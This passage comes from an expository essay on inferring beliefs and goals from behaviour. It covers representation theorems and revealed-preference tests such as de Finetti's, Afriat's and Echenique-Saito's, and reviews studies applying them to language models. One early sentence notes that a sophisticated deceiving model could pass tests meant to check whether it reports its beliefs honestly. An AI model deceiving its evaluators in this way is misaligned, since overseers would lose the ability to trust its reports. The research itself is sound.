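- *Sufficiency*: once we know the stated probability, the model's action should tell us nothing more about the truth. Suppose a model states 30 percent for two patients but diagnoses the disease in only one of them, and such diagnoses tend to be right. The model is then acting on information that its stated probability leaves out.
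- *Monotonicity*: as the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that are relatively better if the patient has the disease.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are essentially all that an outside observer can test without assuming a particular utility function. Passing them doesn't prove that the model reports its beliefs honestly, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

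The researchers used four medical tasks, including the diagnosis of diabetes and structural heart disease, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model stated a probability in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or declined to decide.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15 percent for Llama and by 5 or 6 percent for the other models. Nine combinations clearly met the monotonicity condition, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and one, Llama diagnosing the cause of fever, violated even the weaker version.

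Taken literally, none of the 16 sets of stated probabilities could be the beliefs of a nearly rational agent. But rounding could explain some of these failures. A model that acted on beliefs of 27 and 33 percent but reported both as 30 percent would fail the sufficiency test, even though its reports would differ from its beliefs by only three percentage points.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how much of a model's behavior a single hidden degree of belief could predict. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 questions about the same unknown fact. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They inferred a degree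 of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent. In the best models, one stated probability alone provided over 90 percent of this predictive power. Weaker models often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, mostly did not show this difference. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

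These results support attributing a degree of belief to a capable model, at least about one proposition in one setting. They don't show that its beliefs about related propositions are consistent with one another. Yamin and colleagues tested this consistency separately. The probability that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible value of some further attribute, weighted by how likely each value is. The models' probabilities usually deviated from this rule by much more than a statistical baseline's did, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

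It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The accuracy theorems apply to one set of beliefs at a time. Two conversations could each be consistent and still assign different probabilities to rain, so an analyst has to decide which set of beliefs to score.

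### Accurate beliefs and goals

The accuracy theorems don't include a utility function, so they can't be used to infer what an agent wants. The bread distributor and an umbrella seller may both give rain a probability of 70 percent, even though the distributor hopes for a dry day and the umbrella seller hopes for rain. A weather service's forecasting program could give the same probability and obey every rule of probability without having any preference about the weather. In the medical tasks, two models with identical and perfectly accurate beliefs could diagnose the disease at different thresholds, one at 10 percent because it weights missed cases heavily and the other at 90 percent because it weights false alarms heavily.

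## Theorems and tests for a finite set of choices

Neither the grid system nor a language model has all the preferences that the classical theorems require. The main defense of those theorems is that no agent needs to have all these preferences. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey, Mark Kaplan and James Joyce have argued that a rational agent's preferences only need to be *extendable*, meaning that someone could enlarge them to a rich set that obeys all the axioms. The bread distributor's ranking of his three orders is extendable, because we can add halfway orders, coin tosses and further states to his problem, and rank them all, without changing how he ranks the original three.

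### Preferences that can't be extended

Some small sets of preferences fail this requirement even though they break no axiom directly. Suppose a bettor at a four-horse race makes three judgments:

- Horse 3 is more likely to win than horse 1.
- Horse 4 is more likely to win than horse 2.
- A win by horse 1 or 2 is more likely than a win by horse 3 or 4.

Any two of these judgments are compatible, and the bettor hasn't compared enough events for the three to break transitivity or de Finetti's axiom about adding a common event. The conflict appears when we add the event that horse 2 or 3 wins. Because horse 3 is more likely to win than horse 1, "2 or 3" must be more likely than "1 or 2". Because horse 4 is more likely to win than horse 2, "3 or 4" must be more likely than "2 or 3". By transitivity, "3 or 4" is then more likely than "1 or 2", which contradicts the third judgment. No matter how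 the bettor judges the new event, the enlarged set breaks an axiom.

A critic can object that extendability itself needs a justification. If rationality doesn't require rich preferences, it isn't clear why it should require preferences compatible with rich ones. The bettor, for example, may never have to think about horses 2 and 3 together.

One reply is that the new event only exposes an existing conflict. If the bettor pays a cent in each of the three cases to exchange a $1 bet on the less likely event for one on the more likely event, they are certain to lose three cents, much as the five-state ordering leads to a certain loss. Similarly, a set of statements in logic may leave some questions unanswered, but it must be possible to answer all of them without contradicting the set.

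This reply works well for the bettor, whose judgments conflict under axioms that seem reasonable without extra events. It is less convincing for completeness. An agent with a preferential gap between speed and safety may well have extendable preferences, since any fixed weighting of the two would complete them. But an agent with the completed preferences would respond to small improvements that the original agent ignores, so it is a different agent. The reply also gives the original agent no reason to adopt the completed preferences.

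Extendability also doesn't reveal what an agent believes, because most limited sets of preferences have many extensions. It may not help to define an agent's real beliefs as those it would have if its preferences became rich. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, criticize a similar view about people. They argue that people could come to satisfy the axioms in many ways, and that we have no evidence about what anyone so different from us would believe.

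*A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (Elliott 2017) reduces the theorems' demands in another way, by applying the axioms only to the agent's preferences among outcomes and simple gambles that give one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false. The agent's other preferences can be inconsistent in any way, and even its degrees of belief may break the rules of probability. The theorem therefore requires less consistency than Savage's, but it still needs a large stock of options, including a gamble on every proposition that the agent has a degree of belief in.

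### Scott's cancellation condition

Testing for extendability is much easier when an agent has made only finitely many judgments. Each judgment gives an inequality among unknown numbers, and a computer can check whether some set of numbers satisfies them all. The bettor's judgments require *p*₃ > *p*₁, *p*₄ > *p*₂ and *p*₁ + *p*₂ > *p*₃ + *p*₄. Adding the three inequalities gives *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ on both sides, so there is no solution, because a number can't be greater than itself.

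In 1964 Dana Scott proved that clashes of this kind are the only obstacle to finding a probability. His *cancellation condition* applies to any list of pairs of events, with repeats allowed, in which every state belongs to as many first events as second events. If the agent considers the first event at least as probable as the second in every pair except the last, it must not consider the first event more probable in the last pair. If there are finitely many states and the ordering of events is complete, some probability agrees with the ordering exactly when the cancellation condition holds, no event ranks below the impossible event, and the certain event ranks above the impossible event.

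The condition is necessary because in any such list the probabilities of the first events have the same total as those of the second events, so the first events can't be more probable overall. The proof that it is sufficient uses the fact that if a finite system of linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients has no solution, we can multiply some of the inequalities by whole numbers and add them to get a contradiction such as 0 > 0. Each multiplier is the number of times the corresponding pair must appear in Scott's list. The five-state ordering that satisfies de Finetti's axioms but fits no probability violates the condition on a list of four pairs.

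The same reasoning applies to an agent that has compared only some of the events. If a probability fits those comparisons, an analyst can use it to rank all the other events, and can then use Gaifman and Liu's construction to split the states until P6 holds.

### De Finetti's theorem for stated probabilities

Language models can state probabilities as well as compare events. De Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities can be extended to a probability function over all combinations of the events if and only if no Dutch book exists. A *Dutch book* is a combination of bets, at an agent's stated odds, that is certain to lose the agent money.

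For example, suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election, and a model assigns a probability of 60 percent to each of "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C". Any two of these answers are consistent, so a researcher who checked them only in pairs would find nothing wrong. But exactly two of the three statements will turn out true. If a bet on each statement costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the statement is true, a trader can buy all three for $1.80 and collect $2.

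The economist Isaiah Andrews, in *Revealed Rationality*, measures such a failure by the largest profit a trader can guarantee when the stakes add up to $1. This profit, in dollars, equals the smallest *d* for which moving each stated probability by at most *d* can make the whole set consistent. In the example, the profit is about 6.7 cents, and the smallest change that makes the answers consistent is raising each from 60 to 66.7 percent.

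### Afriat's theorem for purchases

Economists since Paul Samuelson in the 1930s have looked for similar conditions on what people buy. In each round of a budget experiment, an agent is given prices and a fixed income and chooses a bundle of goods it can afford. Buying a bundle *directly reveals* a preference for it over any other bundle that cost no more at the time. A chain of such purchases reveals a preference indirectly. Under the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), an agent that has revealed a preference for bundle X over bundle Y, directly or through a chain, must not buy Y when X is strictly cheaper.

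Here is a case that violates it. The agent has an income of 4 in both rounds.

| Round | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The agent could afford each bundle when it bought the other, with 2 left over. In round 1 it could have had (1, 2), which contains everything in (0, 2) and one more unit of the first good. If its utility rises with the amount of each good, buying (2, 0) means that

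*u*(2, 0) ≥ *u*(1, 2) > *u*(0, 2).

In round 2 it could have had (2, 1), so *u*(0, 2) ≥ *u*(2, 1) > *u*(2, 0). Each bundle would have to be better than the other, so no increasing utility function fits. (A constant function would fit, as it fits any choices at all, which is why the theorem has to assume that the agent wants more.)

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the whole test. A finite set of purchases satisfies it if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them all. An equivalent test looks for a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ for each round *t*, such that for every two rounds *s* and *t*,

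*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at round *t*'s prices − cost of bundle *t* at those prices).

We can think of λₜ as the value of an extra unit of income in round *t*. In the example, the inequalities are *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is false for positive λ. When the inequalities have a solution, we can use it to construct a utility function. This makes the theorem useful for inferring a system's objective from its behavior, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025).

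A finite set of purchases at fixed prices can't refute the assumption that utility is concave or continuous, because if the purchases fit any utility function under which every bundle has a better one nearby, they also fit one that is continuous and concave. Finitely many choices between lotteries can't test continuity either.

Researchers usually report a score as well as whether the agent passes. The *critical cost efficiency index* counts a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. The score is the largest *e* for which the contradictions disappear. A score of 0.95 roughly means that the agent behaves like a utility maximizer that wastes up to 5 percent of its budget. The agent in the table scores 0.5, because each rejected bundle cost half of what it spent.

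### Echenique and Saito's condition for expected utility

GARP tests whether an agent's choices fit a utility function over bundles, but not whether its beliefs and desires combine as expected utility theory requires. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that tests this in 2015. In their setting, the goods are claims that each pay $1 in one state and nothing in the others, so a bundle of claims is a Savage act with payoffs in money. In the following example, the agent has 25 points to spend in the first round and 10 in the second.

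| Round | Price of $1 if it rains | Price of $1 if it stays dry | Payoff bought for rain | Payoff bought for dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 1 point | $10 | $5 |
| 2 | 1 point | 1 point | $4 | $6 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost 15 points in the second round, which is more than the agent had. So some increasing utility function over bundles explains both purchases. But the agent cannot be maximizing expected utility with a single probability of rain if each extra dollar is worth no more to it than the last. In round 1 it chose a larger payoff for rain although rain claims cost twice as much, so it would have to consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. In round 2 it chose a larger payoff for dry weather at equal prices, so it would have to consider rain no more likely than dry weather.

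The general condition applies to any list of pairs of payoffs in which the first payoff in each pair is larger than the second, and each state and each round appears as often among the first payoffs as among the second. The price ratio for a pair is the price of the claim that pays the first payoff divided by the price of the claim that pays the second. The condition requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1. In the example, the pairs are $10 and $5 from round 1 and $6 and $4 from round 2, and the product is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, so the condition fails.

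To see where the condition comes from, let μ(*s*) be the agent's probability of state *s* and *u*′ the value of an extra dollar. An expected utility maximizer that buys some of every claim spends its budget so that

*p*ₜ(*s*) = μ(*s*) *u*′(*x*ₜ(*s*)) / λₜ,

where *p*ₜ(*s*) is the price of a claim on state *s* in round *t*, and *x*ₜ(*s*) is the payoff it buys. Multiply the price ratios over a balanced list, and every μ and every λ cancels. What remains is the value of an extra dollar at larger payoffs divided by its value at smaller ones. If utility is concave, none of these ratios can be above 1. Echenique and Saito also proved the converse, that whenever the condition holds, some probability that gives every state a positive chance and some increasing, concave utility explain the choices.

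Concavity matters more here than in Afriat's theorem. An agent that likes some risks can maximize expected utility and still fail the test.

### Andrews's proposal

Andrews argues that the theorems of de Finetti, Afriat, and Echenique and Saito can be used to evaluate AI systems without knowing the right answers. A researcher generates questions or budgets, records the model's responses, and checks whether they satisfy the theorem's condition. Each theorem also provides a penalty that is zero when some rational agent could have given the responses, so a developer could train a model to reduce the penalty.

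| Theorem | What the model provides | What a pass establishes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | Probabilities of related events | Some probability function fits | Guaranteed profit per dollar staked |
| Afriat | Purchases at varying prices | Some increasing utility fits | 1 minus the cost efficiency index |
| Echenique–Saito | Purchases of claims on states | Some probability and concave utility fit together | 1 minus *E*, a similar index |

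Andrews defines *E* by shrinking the first payoff in each pair before comparing it with the second, until no violation is left. In the rain example *E* is 2/3, because the $6 payoff shrunk to two thirds of its size no longer exceeds the $4 payoff it was paired with.

The main advantage of these conditions is that they are sufficient as well as necessary, so a model that passes has given responses that some rational agent would give, and no further test of the same responses can prove otherwise. Separate checks for particular rules, such as those researchers have used on forecasts, don't guarantee this. For example, the model with three answers of 60 percent would pass every pairwise check. New questions can still reveal a violation, and a model can answer thousands of them cheaply.

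The cost efficiency index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the one the agent bought. Andrews proves that this has zero probability when prices are drawn randomly, the agent spends its whole budget, and its choice in each round depends only on that round's prices and income.

Andrews stresses that a model could meet all these conditions and still have terrible goals or absurd beliefs. Training on Afriat's penalty alone could also teach a model a simple habit instead of making its existing preferences more consistent. For example, a model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods gets a perfect score, because an agent that maximizes the product of the two quantities would make the same choices.

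### Budget experiments on language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind on GPT. The researchers had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at random prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for someone else, or meat and tomatoes. For each kind of choice, they collected 100 sets of 25 rounds. They also gave the same tasks to people. In two separate variations, they stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or listed 11 bundles to choose from.

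| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 listed bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, between 81 and 95 of every 100 sets had no violation of GARP. To measure the test's *power*, its ability to catch inconsistent agents, the researchers simulated agents that chose at random. Of these, 99.9 percent violated GARP, so random choice can't explain GPT-3.5's scores.

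Power against random choice is a weak requirement, though. With only two goods, any cycle of purchases contains two that conflict with each other, so the experiment can't detect failures of transitivity that appear only among three or more purchases. An agent that always spent half its points on each good would also pass the test. Chen and colleagues checked separately that GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good as its price rose, but this half-and-half rule passes that check too. Their fitted utility functions are better evidence against the rule, because they imply that GPT-3.5 would spend about two thirds of its points on the cheaper good when the other cost twice as much.

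Rewording the prices lowered all four scores, even though every budget stayed the same. In choices between itself and another person, GPT-3.5 even tended to buy relatively more of whichever good became more expensive. Listing 11 bundles might slightly lower a consistent agent's score, since a bundle it bought in one round may be affordable in another but not listed. This is probably too small an effect to explain a fall from 0.999 to 0.780. People's scores also fell with both changes, but by less.

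Later studies disagree about whether giving a model a role affects its consistency. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, prompted OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent. The expert's average score was 0.127 and the economist's was 0.298, while two versions of the basic agent scored 0.916 and 0.850. *Revealed Rationality* cites this as evidence that specialized roles reduce consistency.

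But the figures are hard to believe. If the counts of violations refer to sets of 25 choices, as seems likely, 88 of the expert's 100 sets violated GARP. The other 12 must have scored 1, so the 88 averaged about 0.008, which would mean the agent wasted over 99 percent of its budget. The paper also lists three violations and an average of 0.873 for GPT, figures it attributes to Chen and colleagues, but 97 sets without a violation would by themselves bring the average to 0.97. An error in processing the responses seems at least as likely an explanation as an effect of the roles.

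Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found no such effect. They tested four models on risky assets and on sharing money, with 100 sets of 25 rounds for each condition.

| Model | Risky assets | Self or other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.953 | 0.968 |

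Simulated random choosers scored significantly lower than all four models. Assigning the models a gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation made no significant difference in any of 112 comparisons. Putting all 25 rounds in one prompt lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen but not of the two larger models. Replacing free answers with 21 listed options also lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores. In the main experiment the models could see their earlier choices, which may have helped them stay consistent. The scores therefore measure consistency within single conversations, and the models tested are well behind those of late 2026.

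Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models a harder test. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose from 100 sets of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Seror restricted the sets so that each menu worked like a budget, then compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 series of random choices from the same menus.

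Seven models did better than 95 percent of the random sets. About two of the 39 models would do so by luck, so the choices probably have some real structure, but not necessarily in all seven models. None of the seven satisfied GARP exactly. The utility functions that Seror fitted to them peaked near the middle of the scale on every question, so a habit of choosing moderate answers might explain much of the consistency. One Mistral model, not among the seven, wrote in its answer that it had chosen at random because it had no personal preferences.

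According to Andrews, no one seemed to have tested Echenique and Saito's condition on a language model's choices by August 2026. Chen and colleagues' data on choices between risky assets have roughly the right form for such a test. A new experiment with several uncertain states and widely varying prices would have more power, and could show whether one set of beliefs explains all of a model's bets.

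### Many fits and one role at a time

Passing the test would not by itself settle what a model believes and desires. In the first round of the rain example, the agent bought $10 for rain and $5 for dry weather, when the price for rain was twice as high. Any probability of rain that is at least 2/3 but less than 1 can explain this purchase alone. If the probability is 2/3, the agent values every dollar equally. If it is 90 percent, an extra dollar must be worth only 2/9 as much to the agent when it has $10 as when it has $5. More rounds narrow the range, but a finite number may not reduce it to one pair of beliefs and desires. If utility may also depend on the state, a case Echenique and Saito cover with a weaker condition, even unlimited data can't separate beliefs from desires.

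An analyst might treat the whole range of probabilities and utilities as the agent's state of mind. Elliott points out that this attributes a different decision rule to the agent, such as preferring one option to another only if it has higher expected utility on every probability-utility pair in the range. This is a substantive claim that the agent's choices might not support.

Rich data wouldn't remove all of the freedom either. Meacham and Weisberg emphasize that even the classical theorems establish uniqueness only among probability functions. For example, replacing each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2 turns 0, 0.5 and 0.75 into −1, 0 and 2. The new numbers rank events in the same order but aren't probabilities, and with a different decision rule they can account for the same preferences.

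A pass also applies only to the choices tested. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model playing a weather forecaster should have the same beliefs as one playing a farmer. Within a role, however, Andrews counts conflicting answers to different wordings of the same problem as a violation. By that standard, GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores in one price format don't carry over to the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

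Whether an agent passes can depend on which choices the analyst tests together. In the example that violates GARP, each purchase passes when tested alone, since one increasing utility function makes (2, 0) the best purchase at prices (2, 1) and another makes (0, 2) the best at prices (1, 2). Suppose the same model made the first purchase in the role of a baker and the second in the role of a florist. An analyst who treated the roles as separate agents would find both consistent, while one who pooled the purchases would find that no increasing utility function fits them.

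## What can be concluded about an agent's goals

An analyst who can choose how to describe outcomes can present any behavior as expected utility maximization. Rohin Shah showed this by treating an outcome as the complete history of what an agent has observed and done. At each step, the agent gets a utility of 1 if it does what its policy would do after that history, and 0 otherwise. Any policy earns the maximum possible utility under the function built from it in this way.

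For example, the grid system that moves back and forth forever between two cells it never visited in training receives a utility of 1 at every step under Shah's construction, and any system that leaves those cells receives less. But calling it a maximizer of this utility function adds no information beyond what is already in the table of its moves.

The construction needs a small change if attempts can end. Suppose the system is four moves from a corner where the attempt ends, and its table leads there. Following the table earns a total reward of 4, or 1 per move. The system could earn more by forever alternating between a step away from the corner and a step back that follows the table, since every second move would earn 1. Giving no reward after the first departure from the table removes this incentive.

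Shah concluded that the theorems can't by themselves show that an intelligent system will pursue goals. Even a robot controlled by a random number generator maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns every outcome the same utility.

### Outcomes described in advance

A utility function becomes informative when the analyst fixes the outcomes beforehand and describes them coarsely enough that some behavior wouldn't fit. Suppose the analyst decides that all that matters is whether the grid system ever reaches the upper-right corner, where the attempt ends. A table fits this goal only if it leads to the corner from every other cell. Of the 1.1 quadrillion possible tables, about 2.2 billion do so, or two in a million. (The moves must join the 25 cells into a tree that leads to the corner. There are 557,568,000 such trees, and the entry for the corner itself can be any of the four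 moves.)

If the analyst can choose any of the 25 cells as the goal after seeing the table, up to one table in 20,000 will fit. If the outcomes also include the route, every table fits.

A coarse description also predicts behavior in new situations. A system that pursues the corner should still get there when a wall blocks its usual route. The grid system would push against the wall forever, because its only input is its current cell. Even a system whose table leads to the corner from every cell pursues the corner only in the original grid.

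Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure toward coherence is still a pressure toward goals. A defender of this view can add that training rarely allows a preference for going in circles. If the reward is higher for reaching a corner quickly, every wasted move lowers it. This seems right about many systems trained by reinforcement learning. But the argument now depends on the reward, which a designer has already defined in terms of outcomes, and it doesn't extend to inputs that training never covered, such as the cells where the grid system shuttles.

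### Four conclusions of increasing strength

With the outcomes fixed, an observer can draw conclusions of different strengths. Each row of the table also requires everything in the rows above it.

| Conclusion | Further assumptions | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A partial ranking of outcomes | Stable choices among some outcomes, without cycles | The agent won't choose an option that it ranks below another available one |
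| A set of probability–utility pairs | Choices among bets that at least one pair can explain | Any choice on which all the pairs agree |
| A single pair within a tested domain | Fine gradations of chance or outcome, a verdict on close comparisons, no absolute priorities, and utilities that don't depend on the state | Every choice in that domain, including how much risk the agent will accept |
| A single pair that holds generally | The same beliefs and utilities in every context | Choices in situations unlike any that anyone has tested |

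A partial ranking is enough to rule out some choices. The software agent that ranks any update above losing the customers' records won't delete them when it could update instead. But we can't tell from the ranking whether the agent would update tonight at a 0.1 percent risk to the records.

We can learn more from an agent's choices between bets. If an agent would rather win a prize in state 1 than in state 2, and the prize is worth as much to it in either state, its probability for state 1 must be above 0.5. Now suppose it must choose between winning 1 unit of utility in state 1 and winning 3 units in state 2. If state 1 has probability *p*, the bets have expected utilities of *p* and 3(1 − *p*), so the agent should bet on state 1 only if *p* is above 0.75. Its first choice is compatible with both 0.6 and 0.9, so we can't predict the second choice from the first.

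The observer can still predict that the agent would rather win 3 in state 1 than 1 in state 2, because the first bet is better at every probability above 0.5. Another observation might settle the open case. If the agent prefers winning 2 in state 2 to winning 1 in state 1, then *p* is below 2/3, and the agent will also choose to win 3 in state 2.

If the prizes are in dollars, the observer has to consider probabilities and utilities together. For an agent whose utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.63. An agent that gives state 1 a probability of 0.7 would therefore take the $1 bet on state 1 if it had this utility, but would take the $3 bet if it valued every dollar equally.

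Many more bets, with finely graded odds, can narrow the set until its members agree about nearly everything in a domain. But the domain may be small. Buchanan and Foster estimated one model's risk aversion in one prompt format, and that estimate would have predicted the wrong portfolio in another format.

The classical theorems assume that an agent has one preference relation covering every option, and so has the same preferences in every context. A single pair of probability and utility functions can describe a trained agent across contexts only if this assumption holds for it. Whether it does is an empirical question, and choices within one context can't answer it.

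### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

Some researchers start from behavior instead of a preference relation and try to measure *goal-directedness*, the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains and predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

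To calculate MEG, an analyst chooses a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For each level of expected utility that is possible in the environment, the analyst finds the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of skill. The analyst then takes whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and compares its accuracy with that of a uniform guess:

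MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π\*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*))].

Here π is the system's policy, π\* is one of the most random policies, *d* is the system's decision in situation *s*, and *k* is the number of available actions. The sum covers all the system's decisions, the average is over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over the choice of π\*.

In the paper's main example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction is then a policy that does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess gets log 0.5, or −0.69, which is 0.19 lower.

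| How the mouse moves | Goal-directedness toward the cheese |
|---|---|
| At random | 0 |
| Toward the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 |
| Always toward the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behavior perfectly. A mouse that always moves left is just as predictable, but the cheese doesn't help predict it. This mouse would also have scored 0.69 if the analyst had chosen a utility function that rewards moving left.

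MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the analyst allows a wide enough class of utility functions. This is another form of Shah's problem. They avoid it by measuring goal-directedness toward other variables, such as the system's location. They say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs.

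The measure was tested in a grid of 4 by 10 cells with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes pushed the agent upward. The agent got 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling off the cliff and −1 for being anywhere else. As the agent's moves became more random, the measure fell toward zero, both for this reward and for the best-fitting utility function a small neural network could find.

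Another experiment widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those mattered. An observer who relied on the best fit would have attributed a narrower goal to the agent than the one it was optimizing.

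MEG doesn't require the system to rank lotteries or impossible acts, but the analyst must be able to run other policies in the same environment. The score also applies only to the situations the system encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a simpler comparison. It measures how much more likely a policy is to come from optimizing a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing a policy at random. If the two sources are equally common and a classifier gives a policy an 80 percent probability of coming from the first, the ratio is 4. In one version, only some states have a substantial reward, so doing well requires planning further ahead.

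Researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions. The most informative sign was how often a policy chose to stay in its current state, which goal-directed policies did less. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 (7B) to predict either every token of a text or a single random token, and trained a classifier to tell the resulting models apart by their internal activations. This classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems. This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces in a model's activations, but predicting one random token is not much like pursuing a distant goal.

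### A formal version of the intentional stance

The *intentional stance* is Dennett's term for explaining a system by its beliefs and desires. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, found that every system allows such an explanation.

Their theory combines a goal and a set of beliefs in one imaginary environment. This environment receives the system's actions and returns what the system senses, along with a success signal that the system can't see. An analyst can attribute the goal and beliefs to the system if its behavior maximizes its chance of at least one success in this environment. The imaginary environment need not resemble the real one, since the system may have false beliefs.

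Every system is optimal for some environment, even if only a trivial one where its behavior makes no difference. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a system can be the *only* optimal one for some environment exactly when its behavior is deterministic. A randomizing system can't be uniquely optimal because it mixes several deterministic behaviors, and if the mixture is optimal, each of them is too. For a deterministic system, the proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behavior makes success impossible.

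This explanation is much like Shah's utility function, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would ever be useful for explaining a real system. They concede that their theory can't identify the better explanations. They also note that two explanations of the same behavior can be very different in character, whereas under the classical representation theorems they can differ only by fairly simple transformations.

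Their theory also shows how a goal can distort the beliefs that an observer infers. Suppose an agent needs only one success and has a 90 percent chance of succeeding immediately. If it succeeds, action A would bring a second success. If it fails, only action B would bring a first. An agent that can't tell whether it has succeeded should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing to it. An observer who didn't know that the agent needed only one success might conclude that it thought it had probably failed.

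McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on a system's memory or reasoning could help narrow down its possible goals. Such limits can even make a random policy the best one, as they did for the DReST agents, which couldn't remember their earlier choices.

### World models inferred from competence

If a system achieves many different goals, an observer can infer what it has learned about the world without assuming any rationality axioms. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The paper assumes only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal with up to *n* subgoals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

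The proof uses goals that make the agent's choices depend on a probability. Suppose the grid has a slippery floor, and in one cell "up" works only 70 percent of the time. An observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can move left first and then have "up" work at most *k* times in 100 attempts from that cell, or it can move right first and then have "up" work more than *k* times. The agent has to choose between these with its first move. For *k* = 69, a perfect agent moves right, because "up" is more likely than not to work at least 70 times. For *k* = 70, it moves left. The observer can infer the probability of 0.7 from the value of *k* at which the agent switches.

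In general, the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and *n* = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and at most 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a good deal about its environment if it can pursue long enough sequences. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned this, since Richens and colleagues prove that its policy may contain no information about these probabilities.

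They tested the method on an environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. As the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

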